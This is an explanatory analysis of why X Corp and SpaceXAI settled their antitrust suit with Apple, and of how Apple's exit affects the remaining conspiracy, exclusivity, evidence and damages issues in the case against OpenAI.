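SpaceX owns both plaintiffs and has been publicly traded since June 2026, so securities law might require it to disclose some of the terms. A company listed in the US must describe material lawsuits, roughly those a reasonable investor would care about. It must also report any material contract outside its ordinary business within four business days, so the deadline in this case would have been around 18 September.

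Both rules allow large omissions. A company can leave out a damages claim worth less than 10 per cent of its current assets (cash and whatever else it expects to turn into cash within a year). For SpaceX, that could easily be billions of dollars. SpaceX's report for the quarter that ended on 30 September would include a payment from Apple or a new agreement with it only if SpaceX considered it material. A mention there would be strong evidence of a big deal, but the absence of one would be only weak evidence of a small deal, since Apple could pay several hundred million dollars without changing what SpaceX's shares are worth. Apple's annual report has the same problem, because Apple is even bigger.

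The share sale could have been a motive. Companies like to end lawsuits before they sell shares, and SpaceX also settled its suit against the California Coastal Commission, which it had accused of "naked political discrimination" for voting against more rocket launches from a base in Santa Barbara. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Settles Political Bias Suit Against California Agency* reported that the two sides had reached a conditional agreement and filed the terms under seal as SpaceX prepared for an offering that could value it at more than $2 trillion.

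If SpaceX wanted the Apple suit out of the way for investors, though, it should have settled before its shares began trading on 12 June, not three months later. Its AI company also appealed on 13 July against the dismissal of its trade-secret suit against OpenAI. If SpaceX had been trying to reduce litigation, it would probably have dropped that case.

### A place for Grok on Apple's devices

X Corp and xAI sued partly because Apple had put ChatGPT and not Grok inside Siri, so Apple could have ended the case by offering to add Grok too. There is a precedent for Musk's companies dropping a lawsuit in exchange for business. In August 2024, X Corp sued a group of advertisers in Texas, accusing them of an illegal boycott. Two months later it dropped Unilever, the consumer goods company, from the suit and kept suing the others. X said it had reached an agreement with Unilever and would continue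 their partnership.

If Apple had agreed to something similar for Grok, Grok would probably be in Siri by now, or at least have been announced. Neither side would have much reason to hide the agreement, since SpaceXAI would want iPhone owners to know and Apple could show regulators that it wasn't favouring ChatGPT. X also announced its Unilever agreement at once.

In mid-November, ChatGPT was still the only outside chatbot in Siri. That doesn't rule out a deal over Grok, because Apple often adds features in updates months after a main release, and it could have agreed to include Grok once it opened Siri to other chatbots generally. Apple had been promising since 2024 to work with more chatbots, so such an agreement would have been a small concession.

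Grok would also be an awkward product for Apple to endorse. In January 2026, after people had used Grok to make sexualised pictures of real women and children, three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove both Grok and X from their app stores. Apple may be willing to offer Grok in its App Store but unwilling to build it into Siri.

### Satellites and mobile service

Apple and SpaceX have satellite phone service to discuss as well as chatbots. An iPhone out of range of phone masts can send short messages by satellite, for example to call for help. SpaceX sells a competing service through T-Mobile, using its Starlink satellites, and wants a much larger role than supplying T-Mobile.

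SpaceX's plans became clear in the weeks after the settlement. On 8 October it struck a deal for nationwide radio frequencies in the 800 MHz range, which work well inside buildings. *SpaceX Strikes Deal to Acquire Nationwide Spectrum for Starlink Mobile* (Levytam, 2026) explains that the company wants to combine satellite and ground coverage. The next day, *SpaceX to become ‘major mobile carrier’ in US with Starlink Mobile upgrades* (Christoffel, 2026) reported that the company intended to become a major US mobile carrier. In November it chose the chipmaker Qualcomm to supply the base stations, according to *SpaceX Strikes Deal with Qualcomm for Terrestrial Component of Starlink Mobile Network* (Jewett, 2026).

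This gives SpaceX a strong reason to be on good terms with Apple. By the plaintiffs' count, about two in three American smartphones are iPhones, and few people would sign up with a carrier that didn't support theirs. Apple decides which frequencies an iPhone can use, and it supplies the settings that make the phone work on each carrier's network. Apple's cooperation is particularly important for the frequencies that SpaceX agreed to buy from EchoStar in September 2025 for about $17 billion. Musk said at the time that phones would need new chips to use them. If Apple left those chips out of iPhones, most Americans couldn't use a service that relied on those frequencies.

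If satellites or phone service were behind the settlement, Apple will probably announce support for Starlink Mobile or make a future iPhone that works on its frequencies. It may be too early for either. SpaceX must have been negotiating its October deals in September, so the timing hints at a connection. This is also the only explanation under which the parent company had much more at stake than the two plaintiffs did.

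There is considerable evidence against this explanation. Apple already has a satellite partner, Globalstar, with which it launched its emergency service in 2022. In November 2024 it committed up to $1.5 billion more to Globalstar (MacDailyNews, *Apple to invest up to $1.5 billion more in Globalstar*, 2024). In April 2026 Amazon agreed to buy Globalstar. *Amazon Gets Serious About Satellite Service for Phones* (Brome, 2026) reports that Amazon will keep running the iPhone features and plans to launch more advanced satellites for phones from 2028, in direct competition with SpaceX. US regulators have since approved the $11.5 billion purchase (Popa, *FCC approves Amazon Leo’s $11.5bn deal to buy Globalstar*, 2026). Apple therefore seems to be tying itself more closely to SpaceX's rival.

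In 2022, Apple also turned down Musk's offer of exclusive satellite service for $5 billion up front, The Information reported in 2025.

Apple and SpaceX have also worked together without settling their disputes. Apple made iPhones compatible with T-Mobile's Starlink service in early 2025, and Globalstar has paid SpaceX, largely with Apple's money, to launch satellites that serve iPhones. Apple sells iPhones through almost any carrier that wants them. SpaceX might still have worried that a bitter trial in March 2027 would make Apple slower to help. That would be a reasonable worry, but SpaceX could have had it without any satellite deal.

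### Dependence on the App Store

X Corp and SpaceXAI distribute X and Grok to iPhone owners through Apple's App Store, which makes it uncomfortable for them to sue Apple. Apple reviews every update, takes up to 30 per cent of in-app subscription payments, and can remove an app that breaks its rules.

Musk has ended a dispute with Apple over the App Store before. On 28 November 2022 he accused Apple of threatening to remove Twitter, as X was then called, from the store. Two days later he met Tim Cook at Apple's headquarters and said it had been a misunderstanding.

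But X Corp and xAI depended on the App Store just as much in August 2025, when they chose to sue. Dependence can explain the settlement only if something changed in the following year, and it is hard to see what. If Apple had started to punish them, Musk would probably have complained publicly, as he usually does. Punishing them for suing would also have given them excellent evidence for their antitrust case. When the senators asked Apple to remove X and Grok in the middle of the lawsuit, Apple had a respectable excuse to do so, but it kept both apps in the App Store.

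A smaller concession by Apple is a more plausible explanation. The dispute began with Musk's posts about App Store rankings, and *Elon Musk's X Corp and SpaceXAI just moved to dismiss their lawsuit* (Bonk, 2026) still described the suit as being about the suppression of apps like Grok. The complaint, as quoted in MacTech's *Federal judge blocks Elon Musk’s ridiculous lawsuit against Apple* (2026), also accused Apple of having "dragged out" its reviews of competing apps. Apple could have settled that part with little difficulty by promising to review Grok's updates within a set number of days. Outsiders would find such a promise almost impossible to detect, because only SpaceXAI and Apple know how long each review takes, whereas anyone with an iPhone could check whether Apple was recommending Grok.

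### Did Apple's changes to Siri remove the grievance?

Apple came to rely less on ChatGPT during the lawsuit. It based the new Siri on Google's models and stopped suggesting ChatGPT to people who hadn't asked for it. The new version came out on 14 September, the same day X Corp and SpaceXAI dropped their claims against Apple.

The close timing probably means little. Apple had shown the new Siri in June, so the plaintiffs had known about it for three months, and Apple releases its main iPhone update in mid-September every year.

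A bigger problem with this explanation is that if the changes to Siri weakened the case against Apple, they weakened the case against OpenAI just as much, because both rest on the same contract and the same prompts from iPhones. Yet the plaintiffs hired a well-known trial lawyer to pursue OpenAI, when one would expect them to lose interest in both defendants or at least narrow what they wanted from OpenAI. The changes also didn't help Grok, which still isn't part of Siri, and Musk also complained about Apple's agreement with Google when Apple announced it in January.

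Once Apple had started to change how it runs Siri, X Corp and SpaceXAI could have had less to gain from a court order requiring changes. They would then have been left mainly with a claim for past losses, which a payment could settle.

### A common opponent

On 10 July, nine weeks before it settled with Musk's companies, Apple sued OpenAI for allegedly stealing trade secrets. SpaceXAI had lost its own trade-secret case against OpenAI less than a month earlier, according to Law360's *X.AI Corp. et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al*. Both Apple and SpaceXAI alleged that OpenAI had taken their secrets by hiring their staff.

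This explains the choice of defendant better than most of the alternatives, and it also fits the dates. In May the plaintiffs seemed, if anything, to be getting on better with OpenAI than with Apple. Court records show that before a hearing that month, the plaintiffs and OpenAI had resolved all the substantive requests in the plaintiffs' motion for OpenAI's documents, while the motion for Apple's documents still needed a ruling (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2026). Whatever brought the plaintiffs and Apple together seems to have happened over the summer.

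Apple's dispute with OpenAI has continued since. *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets* (Levytam, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI agreed not to use the trade secrets at issue and to have specialists copy the contents of 14 employees' devices. The same week, OpenAI accused a former employee of taking OpenAI's files to Apple, Law360 reported.

But sharing an opponent doesn't mean that Apple and the plaintiffs are working together. If Apple had agreed to help them, its executives would probably testify willingly at the trial in March, or describe the ChatGPT deal less favourably than Apple did in 2025. Apple has strong reasons not to help. It signed the ChatGPT contract, and a verdict that it was illegal would encourage other chatbot companies to sue Apple over it. Apple also still offers ChatGPT in Siri.

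A weaker version of this explanation doesn't assume any cooperation. Before July, Apple may have felt that leaving the case would be disloyal to OpenAI, or would at least damage a useful partnership. After July, it had little of that partnership left to protect. This would explain why Apple became willing to settle alone, but not why Musk's companies were willing to drop it from the suit.

### The cost and exposure of discovery

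The case had grown very large. By 12 May, the court's list of filings and orders had reached 271 entries, about twice as many as in January. In one fortnight in April, OpenAI and the plaintiffs filed three motions demanding documents, and X Corp accused OpenAI of having "persistently evaded" its requests, according to Law360.

Saving legal costs is a good reason to settle early, but by September each side had already spent most of what it would spend on collecting evidence, because discovery was due to end on 31 July. Dropping Apple could still save the plaintiffs money at trial, but only part of the expense.

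Avoiding embarrassment could matter more to Musk than money, but a wish to keep his emails private would have been a reason to settle with OpenAI, not to drop Apple. In June the court ordered X Corp to produce relevant emails from Musk's accounts at SpaceX and Tesla, and both defendants stood to benefit (Koenig, 2026, *Musk's SpaceX, Tesla Emails Fair Game For Apple, OpenAI*). OpenAI was the defendant that had fought for the emails, and dropping Apple does nothing to keep them private while OpenAI is still in the case.

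Leaving the case benefited Apple too. Its executives wouldn't have to sit at the defendants' table for weeks while lawyers read out their emails about competitors. Apple also faces the US government's smartphone suit, where the government could use anything embarrassing that came out in Fort Worth. However, Apple couldn't take back the documents it had already handed over.

The end of discovery may also have mattered because both sides then knew what was in the files. Until then, X Corp and SpaceXAI could hope to find an email proving that Apple had promised to keep Grok out of Siri. Such an email would have let them demand a great deal from Apple, but if they found none, it was sensible to drop Apple. Many cases settle at this stage for that reason. This would help explain the timing of the dismissal, but it is consistent with either a large payment or none.

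### A simpler trial

Dropping Apple leaves the jury with only OpenAI to judge. X Corp and SpaceXAI no longer have to prove that Apple monopolised smartphones, which was probably their weakest claim, and they face only one team of defence lawyers. They may also have considered that many jurors in Texas will own iPhones and that people tend to like their phones.

If the plaintiffs dropped Apple mainly to simplify the trial, one would expect them to trim the rest of the case too, for instance by giving up the conspiracy claim, which is hard to explain to a jury when one of the two alleged conspirators is absent. They hadn't done so when they dropped Apple. They could also have simplified the trial less drastically by abandoning the smartphone claim and keeping Apple as a defendant on the ChatGPT deal, where the evidence was best.

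The plaintiffs were also under no time pressure. The trial had already moved to March, so they still had six months, and a summary judgment ruling might have narrowed the case without their having to concede anything. Under the original schedule that MLex reported, they would have been five weeks from trial and facing hard choices about what to present.

The plaintiffs also didn't need a settlement with secret terms to simplify their case. But wanting a simpler case can explain why they were happy to drop Apple in return for little once it offered something.

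### What the judge's reading makes less likely

Pittman is the only neutral person known to have read the agreement, and Law360 reported that he found it irrelevant to the case against OpenAI. That finding is the best public evidence of what the agreement contains. It makes terms that would have helped OpenAI's lawyers less likely, but it is almost no help in judging what else the agreement might include.

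| What the settlement might contain | Would it matter to the case against OpenAI? | After the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| A promise by Apple to help the plaintiffs | Yes, because jurors could doubt Apple's witnesses | Much less likely |
| A statement about whether the ChatGPT contract was exclusive | Yes, because exclusivity is the central dispute | Much less likely |
| A place for Grok in Siri | Probably, as it would suggest that OpenAI's contract didn't keep Grok out | Somewhat less likely |
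| A payment from Apple | Mostly later, if OpenAI loses | Hardly affected |
| Faster reviews of Grok's updates | Very little | Hardly affected |
| Support for Starlink on iPhones | No | Hardly affected |
| Nothing beyond each side paying its own costs | No | Slightly more likely |

The row about Siri is the least certain. A judge might have treated a deal for Grok as irrelevant, reasonably thinking that an agreement made in September 2026 doesn't show what Apple was free to do in 2024.

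The finding also covers only the agreement's terms, not the parties' motives. Apple may have settled because it was furious with OpenAI, and X Corp and SpaceXAI may have settled because they had found nothing useful in Apple's files, but lawyers don't write such things into a contract. The agreement would look ordinary whether the reason for it was cost, weak evidence or a simpler trial.

Pittman may not have seen every agreement between the companies. Law360 reported that he asked for a copy of the settlement. But the satellite and phone business belongs to SpaceX, which isn't a plaintiff, so SpaceX and Apple could have put any deal on it in a separate contract. The companies would have had no obvious reason to give him that contract unless the settlement mentioned it.

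## Can the claims against OpenAI succeed without Apple as a defendant?

The claims can succeed without Apple as a defendant because a plaintiff can sue only one party to an illegal agreement. But X Corp and SpaceXAI still have to convince a jury that the ChatGPT deal kept other chatbots out of Siri, and much of the evidence for that comes from Apple, which no longer has to take part in the trial. Apple's absence makes the conspiracy claim noticeably harder to prove but affects the other claims less than one might expect.

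### Suing one side of an agreement

A conspiracy needs at least two members. The Supreme Court held in *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984) that a company can't conspire with a subsidiary it wholly owns, and later courts have extended the rule to many companies under common control. A claim that the three OpenAI defendants conspired with one another would therefore probably fail, so X Corp and SpaceXAI have to show that OpenAI conspired with Apple.

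A jury can find that Apple took part in the alleged conspiracy even if Apple isn't a defendant. In *Temple v. Synthes* (1990), a man sued the maker of a metal device after its screws broke inside his back, but he didn't sue the surgeon or the hospital in the same case. The trial court dismissed the case because he wouldn't add them, and the Fifth Circuit agreed. The Supreme Court reversed without hearing oral argument, saying that people who jointly cause a harm don't all have to be defendants in the same lawsuit.

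The court relied partly on *Lawlor*, the cinema poster case, which applied the same rule to antitrust. The second suit in *Lawlor* named several film studios that the first had left out. Those studios could not use the first dismissal as a defense, because the plaintiffs hadn't needed to include them in the first suit and the studios' liability didn't depend entirely on the guilt of the original defendants.

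OpenAI could similarly argue that there is nobody left for it to have conspired with, because the plaintiffs have permanently given up their claims against Apple. That might work if a jury had cleared Apple, but Apple settled. An old rule held that releasing one wrongdoer released all of them, whatever the parties intended, but the Supreme Court rejected it for antitrust cases in *Zenith v. Hazeltine* (1971).

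Suing only the supplier is also normal in exclusive dealing cases. In *ZF Meritor v. Eaton* (2012), a maker of truck transmissions sued its main competitor, Eaton, over long-term contracts with all four of the big North American truck makers, but didn't sue the truck makers themselves. The contracts tied discounts to how much each truck maker bought from Eaton, though they didn't ban other suppliers. A jury found Eaton liable, and the federal appeals court in Philadelphia upheld the finding.

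Courts often refuse to cancel a contract unless everyone who signed it is a party to the case, so OpenAI may object if X Corp and SpaceXAI ask Judge Pittman to cancel its ChatGPT deal with Apple. That objection wouldn't stop the plaintiffs from seeking damages.

### What the jury must still decide about Apple

The remaining claims depend on Apple's conduct to different degrees.

| Remaining claim | Does the jury have to find that the deal kept other chatbots out of Siri? | Do Apple's motives matter? |
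|---|---|---|
| The ChatGPT deal unreasonably restrained trade (Section 1) | Yes | Not much, since a reluctant partner can still make an illegal agreement |
| OpenAI monopolised chatbots or tried to (Section 2) | Almost certainly, because the deal is the main thing OpenAI is accused of doing | No |
| Apple and OpenAI conspired to monopolise (Section 2) | In practice, yes | Yes, because Apple must have shared the aim |
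| The same conduct harmed competition in Texas | As for the matching federal claim | As for the matching federal claim |

Exclusivity matters to every row of the table. If Apple was free to add Grok and chose not to, OpenAI only won a customer, which is legal. iClarified (2026) reported that both companies deny the deal was exclusive, but a jury can't treat their lawyers' arguments as evidence.

The simplest proof would be a clause in the contract. Both sides should have the contract by now, and jurors can read it whether or not Apple is a defendant.

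An unwritten understanding is harder to prove. In *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984), a weedkiller distributor claimed that Monsanto had cut it off under an agreement to keep prices up. The Supreme Court held that a plaintiff in that position needs evidence tending to exclude the possibility that the companies acted independently. Apple's two years without adding a second chatbot wouldn't be enough by itself, because a cautious company might have made the same choice on its own. An email from OpenAI asking Apple to hold Gemini back, followed by a reply agreeing to wait, would be enough.

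The plaintiffs had at least some chance of finding such an email, because Magistrate Judge Ray made Apple search its documents about the Google deal for references to exclusivity. *Court grants Musk's bid to add Craig Federighi to Apple/OpenAI lawsuit* (Mendes, 2026) states as fact that the ChatGPT deal isn't exclusive, but no court has decided that.

Apple's apparent lack of a motive is less of a problem for the Section 1 claim than it looks. In *Spectators' Communication Network v. Colonial Country Club* (2001), a dispute over radio broadcasts at a golf tournament, the Fifth Circuit held that a company can join an illegal agreement without any interest of its own in reducing competition, as long as a party with that interest enticed or pressured it into knowingly going along. So the plaintiffs could argue that OpenAI wanted exclusivity and Apple gave it in return for a good chatbot on good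 terms.

The plaintiffs would still need to say what the inducement was. Bloomberg reported in June 2024 that Apple wasn't paying OpenAI for ChatGPT. Apple earns commission when someone subscribes to ChatGPT through the iPhone, but it would earn commission on Grok subscriptions too. Nothing public suggests that Apple would have lost money by adding a second chatbot, whereas Eaton's customers stood to lose their discounts.

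OpenAI also argues that Grok couldn't have worked inside Apple Intelligence for technical reasons, according to 9to5Mac. If that is right, the contract made no difference to Grok. But Apple's engineers are best placed to testify to this, and OpenAI can no longer count on Apple to bring them to court.

### How much of the market did the deal close off?

Even a completely exclusive deal is legal if it closes off too little of the market. The Fifth Circuit applied this rule strictly in *Apani Southwest v. Coca-Cola Enterprises* (2002). The city of Lubbock, Texas, had agreed to sell only one bottler's drinks in its public buildings. A water company shut out of those buildings sued, arguing that the 27 buildings were the relevant market. The court threw out the case because people in Lubbock could buy water in many other places.

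OpenAI will probably say that Siri is like the 27 buildings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 Americans use chatbots and 65 of them have iPhones. If half of those iPhones are recent enough to run the ChatGPT option, about 32 people could use it. If a quarter of those 32 would never install another chatbot, the deal puts 8 people, or 8 per cent of the market, out of Grok's reach. Courts usually look for 40 or 50 per cent.

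If the jury counts only chatbots built into phones, as X Corp and SpaceXAI want, all 32 people matter. But few people choose a chatbot by whether it is built into their phone, and Grok's users came to it through X, the web and an ordinary app.

The plaintiffs' economist has to make the same calculation whether or not Apple is a defendant, and that calculation is probably the weakest part of their case on the ChatGPT deal.

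Two of the claims, attempted monopolisation and conspiracy, require proof of intent. For attempted monopolisation, the only intent the plaintiffs must prove is OpenAI's, and its emails are the natural evidence. For conspiracy, they must also show that Apple wanted OpenAI to monopolise chatbots or knowingly accepted that outcome in exchange for protection of the iPhone. The argument from *Spectators'* helps less here, because a company that gave in to a supplier's demand hasn't necessarily adopted the supplier's aim.

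### Can OpenAI still be liable over smartphones?

The claims against OpenAI can in principle succeed without Apple as a defendant. Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's X Corp, SpaceXAI resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026), a Reuters story, describes the alleged conspiracy as covering both smartphones and chatbots. A company can be liable for conspiring to help another firm monopolise a market in which it sells nothing itself. For example, a lorry firm that conspires with a cement maker to drive out the cement maker's competitors can be liable even if it sells no cement.

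The plaintiffs would have to show that OpenAI specifically meant to protect Apple's position in smartphones. That is hard to believe, because OpenAI had also tried to get ChatGPT onto Samsung's phones, and Apple's trade-secret suit accuses it of speeding up its own hardware business, according to Law360's *Quinn Emanuel To Rep OpenAI In Apple Trade Secrets Fight*.

The plaintiffs' evidence is also thin, since Ray refused to give them more of Apple's files on smartphone competition. They would have to prove Apple's monopoly from the other evidence they had collected, without Apple as a defendant at trial.

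A late November account of the case in 凤凰网 mentions only the chatbot market. One journalist's summary doesn't show that the plaintiffs have dropped the smartphone theory, but dropping it would be sensible. They can still tell jurors that most Americans with a smartphone have an iPhone when they argue about how much of the chatbot market the deal closed off. That fact is much easier to prove than a smartphone monopoly, which they don't need to prove for this argument.

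The App Store accusations are in a similar position. OpenAI doesn't rank apps or review updates, so it could be liable for Apple's treatment of Grok only if that treatment was part of a joint plan. According to Mendes, xAI claimed that the ChatGPT deal had influenced the rankings. To use that claim against OpenAI, the plaintiffs need evidence that the two companies agreed on it, such as a message asking Apple to keep Grok's ranking low. If they can show only that Grok ranked lower than Musk thought it should, Pittman may well keep the subject out of the trial.

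### Getting Apple's evidence in front of the jury

The plaintiffs dismissed Apple six weeks after discovery was due to end, so they and OpenAI should already have most of the evidence they were going to get from Apple. Both sides can keep using the documents Apple handed over and its employees' depositions.

They can't count on new material from Apple. A party to a lawsuit must correct and update what it has produced, but a company that has left the case no longer has to. Ray's order on Apple's weekly reports about the ChatGPT integration covered the period up to 31 July. If OpenAI wants to show jurors how few people use ChatGPT in the version of Siri released in September, it will have to rely on its own records or persuade Pittman to reopen discovery. It would then have to subpoena Apple, and any dispute over the documents would normally start in a California court.

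The court's power to compel live testimony is also limited. A federal court can usually order a witness to attend a trial only within 100 miles of where the witness lives, works or regularly does business in person. It can require longer travel within the same state if the witness is a party or a party's officer, or wouldn't face substantial expense. Apple's headquarters is well over a thousand miles from Fort Worth, so Pittman can't force Craig Federighi to testify there in person.

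He couldn't have done so while Apple was a defendant either, because the limit also protects parties' executives. But Apple would have wanted to send witnesses then, as companies facing a claim for billions of dollars usually do. Now that Apple no longer faces a verdict, its executives have little reason to attend.

There are some ways around this:

- **Recorded depositions.** Either side can play the deposition of a witness who is more than 100 miles from the court. This is how jurors will probably hear most of Apple's evidence. If Tim Cook never gave a deposition, they may not hear from him at all.
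- **Apple's staff in Texas.** Apple employs thousands of people in Austin, and Pittman could order one of them to travel to Fort Worth if the cost was modest. But the people who negotiated with OpenAI probably work in California.
- **Video link.** A judge can allow a witness to testify remotely for a good reason. The Ninth Circuit held in *In re Kirkland* (2023) that the 100-mile limit applies even then, so an unwilling witness in California can refuse. That ruling doesn't bind a Texas court, but an order against a Californian witness might need a Californian court to enforce it.

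A recorded deposition suits only some witnesses. Lawyers can choose which passages to play, but they can't ask about something that came up at trial the day before, and jurors can find hours of video dull.

### Apple's emails and the hearsay rule

Apple's exit also makes its emails harder to use as evidence. Courts generally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside the courtroom and offered to prove that it is true, because the other side can't question whoever made it. A broad exemption covers an opponent's own statements, so X Corp and SpaceXAI could use Apple's emails against Apple while it was a defendant. That exemption didn't automatically let them use the emails against OpenAI, which is now the only defendant.

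If an Apple manager had emailed a colleague, "We can't add Grok because we promised OpenAI we wouldn't," that would be close to the proof the plaintiffs need, but OpenAI would object that it was hearsay. The plaintiffs could argue that the email was a business record, though courts are wary of applying that exception to casual messages between colleagues. If they had asked the manager about the email in a deposition, they could also play the answer at trial.

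Or they might use the rule that allows a conspirator's statements as evidence against the other conspirators. Pittman would first have to find it more likely than not that a conspiracy existed and that the email furthered it. The Supreme Court held in *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987) that a judge can consider the disputed statement itself in making this finding, but under the present rules the statement alone isn't enough.

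The hearsay rule slightly favours OpenAI, at least for messages that stayed inside Apple, because the emails that help OpenAI may be easier to use at trial. The rule has an exception for statements about what the speaker intended or wanted at the time, and lawyers often use it to show why a customer chose one supplier over another. If the manager had written, "I don't want Grok in Siri because it isn't safe enough," OpenAI could probably show the jury that message as evidence of Apple's reasons. The exception doesn't cover a person's memory of a past event, such as having made a promise to OpenAI.

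Apple's exit has the least effect on the most valuable evidence about exclusivity, the messages between Apple and OpenAI. Anything OpenAI wrote to Apple is OpenAI's own statement, so the plaintiffs can use it against OpenAI without a hearsay problem. Any offer or promise Apple made in reply isn't hearsay either, because it was part of making the agreement.

### What can jurors hear about the settlement?

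Under Rule 408, X Corp and SpaceXAI can't tell jurors that Apple settled because it knew the deal was illegal, and OpenAI can't tell them that the plaintiffs dismissed Apple because they had no case.

The Fifth Circuit has enforced the rule strictly. In *Kennon v. Slipstreamer* (1986), a product liability case, the trial judge told jurors that other defendants had settled for ten dollars. The appeals court overturned the verdict. It accepted that a judge might mention a settlement to explain a defendant's absence, but disclosing the amount didn't help explain that and could have made jurors think the claims were worthless.

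Pittman will have to address Apple's absence with the jury, because jurors will hear the company's name throughout the trial. He could tell them that Apple was once a defendant but no longer is, and that they shouldn't guess why. Lawyers for both sides will probably argue over the wording before the trial, since "settled", "resolved" and "dismissed" leave different impressions.

The rule lets a lawyer use a settlement to show that a witness is biased, but OpenAI hasn't seen this settlement, so its lawyers would struggle to question a witness about it.

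Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI gives OpenAI a better reason to call Apple's witnesses biased, and the rule on settlements doesn't cover that lawsuit. But to bring it up, OpenAI's lawyers would have to tell a Texas jury that Apple accuses their client of stealing trade secrets, which they may prefer not to mention. The plaintiffs could argue that Apple's witnesses are biased in OpenAI's favor, since Apple still offers ChatGPT in Siri and signed the contract it would be defending.

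### Blaming Apple

Defence lawyers often blame an absent party, a tactic known as the empty chair. It suits OpenAI well because Apple designed Siri, decided which chatbots to include in it, and runs the App Store. OpenAI can argue that if Musk's companies wanted Grok in Siri, they should have pursued the matter with Apple, and that they did so before dropping it.

The last part of that argument comes very close to using the settlement as evidence, and Pittman might not allow it. The rest legitimately addresses whether an exclusive agreement existed, because a decision Apple made alone isn't an agreement.

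OpenAI has to be careful about how it blames Apple, though. It can defend itself by arguing that Apple had good reasons to start with one partner. But if it argues that Apple shut everyone else out without OpenAI's involvement, it could persuade jurors that Grok was shut out, and they might then look again at the contract OpenAI signed. Arguing that Apple was more to blame wouldn't help either, because federal antitrust law doesn't divide liability by each conspirator's share of the fault.

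Gary Bornstein, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, has experience describing Apple's control of the iPhone from his work for Epic Games, but that work also puts him in a slightly awkward position. Epic's case depends in part on the idea that developers have no good substitute for the channels Apple controls, while OpenAI wants jurors to believe that Grok can reach iPhone owners perfectly well without Siri. Lawyers make different arguments for different clients, though, and the plaintiffs probably can't quote Epic's briefs to the jury.

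X Corp and SpaceXAI can also take advantage of Apple's absence by describing it as a monopolist that made a secret deal, with nobody from Apple there to object. OpenAI would have to decide how much of its time to spend defending a company it is fighting in California.

### Does Apple's exit help or hurt the plaintiffs?

OpenAI failed to persuade Pittman that the settlement's terms might undermine the remaining claims, but there is a good argument that Apple's exit weakens those claims whatever the terms are.

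The plaintiffs originally argued that two monopolists protected each other. With Apple gone, they can present only half of that case directly and must rely for the rest on video testimony and on emails that OpenAI will try to exclude. Jurors may also find it odd that the plaintiffs are pursuing the company that supplied the chatbot when Apple decided what went into Siri, and OpenAI can raise this point without mentioning the settlement. Apple's absence is a serious difficulty for the conspiracy claim because the jury must decide what Apple wanted without hearing its side in person.

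Apple's absence could also help the plaintiffs, because Apple would have been the more convincing defendant. The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp expected Apple to defend the deal on security and operational grounds. Apple could have had Federighi testify that it was being careful with its customers' private questions, and he would probably have been believable. OpenAI can offer the same justification, but it has no firsthand knowledge of why Apple began with one chatbot. If the depositions don't cover that point well, OpenAI may have trouble proving its best justification for the contract.

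The plaintiffs may also benefit from a simpler trial, and other antitrust plaintiffs have won after releasing some defendants. In 2023 two large estate agency groups, Anywhere and RE/MAX, settled a lawsuit over agents' commissions shortly before the trial in Kansas City. The jury still found that the remaining defendants had conspired, and set damages at nearly $1.8 billion.

That comparison makes X Corp and SpaceXAI's case look somewhat stronger than it is. The home sellers in Kansas City still had a trade association and two other companies as defendants at trial, and they objected to a written rule. In Texas, X Corp and SpaceXAI have one defendant and a contract that both signatories say isn't exclusive.

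Apple's exit probably hurts the conspiracy claim and makes little difference to the others. If the plaintiffs have a message in which OpenAI asked Apple to keep competitors out, they can still show it to the jury. Without such a message, keeping Apple as a defendant would have let them cross-examine it at trial, but it wouldn't have made the deal exclusive. They would also still have had to explain how a feature inside Siri could close off a large part of the chatbot market.

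OpenAI may be able to raise these points before trial, on summary judgment. Pittman can ask the plaintiffs at that stage to identify their evidence of exclusivity, and the *Monsanto* rule applies there too. He would work mostly from documents and deposition transcripts, so Apple's absence would matter even less than at trial.

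## What could OpenAI have to pay or change if it loses?

OpenAI could owe three times whatever loss X Corp and SpaceXAI prove, minus anything Apple has already paid them for the same loss, and it couldn't make Apple contribute. Judge Pittman could also order OpenAI to change how it deals with phone makers. But such an order couldn't put Grok into Siri, so damages are probably the bigger threat.

### Treble damages

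Under the Clayton Act, a 1914 law that supplements the Sherman Act, the judge must triple the damages a private plaintiff proves. If the jury finds a loss of $1 billion, OpenAI would owe $3 billion in damages. It would also have to pay the plaintiffs' reasonable legal fees. Even if it wins, OpenAI will normally have to pay its own legal fees.

Congress tripled antitrust damages to give injured companies a reason to sue and to discourage violations that often go unnoticed. The jurors in Fort Worth shouldn't hear about the trebling. The Fifth Circuit held in *Pollock & Riley v. Pearl Brewing* (1974) that judges shouldn't mention it to jurors, who might respond by awarding less.

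The Texas claims add little to what OpenAI could have to pay. Texas law triples damages only if the conduct was wilful or flagrant, and a plaintiff that wins damages under federal law can't collect again under state law for substantially the same conduct.

### Why Apple wouldn't have to share the bill

Members of an illegal agreement are jointly and severally liable, so each can owe the whole loss. If two concrete suppliers fix prices and overcharge a builder, the builder can collect everything from either one. Under federal antitrust law, the supplier that paid can't then sue the other for a share, though many other areas of law allow such a claim, called contribution.

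The rule comes from a case that began in 1975, when a construction company sued Texas Industries, alleging that it had conspired to raise the price of ready-mix concrete around New Orleans. The plaintiff didn't name the other alleged conspirators, but Texas Industries learned who they were during discovery and tried to make them pay part of any damages, which is known as contribution. The Fifth Circuit refused to allow it in *Wilson Abraham Construction Corporation v. Texas Industries Inc* (1979). Appeals courts disagreed at the time, as the Eighth Circuit had allowed contribution in another antitrust case.

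The Supreme Court sided with the Fifth Circuit in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981). Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for a unanimous court that nothing in the antitrust laws suggested Congress had wanted judges to add to or change the remedies in those laws. He concluded that whether to allow contribution was a question for Congress. Congress considered several bills on the subject around that time but never passed one.

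The rule can reasonably be called unfair, because a plaintiff can release the main wrongdoer for little money and collect nearly everything from a minor one. Its defenders usually argue that a company that might have to pay for everybody has a stronger reason to stay out of a conspiracy or to settle early. The rule also spares courts from deciding how much of the blame belongs to each conspirator.

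Under the rule, OpenAI could have to pay all the damages even if a jury thought Apple was mostly responsible for keeping Grok out of Siri. OpenAI couldn't then sue Apple for a share.

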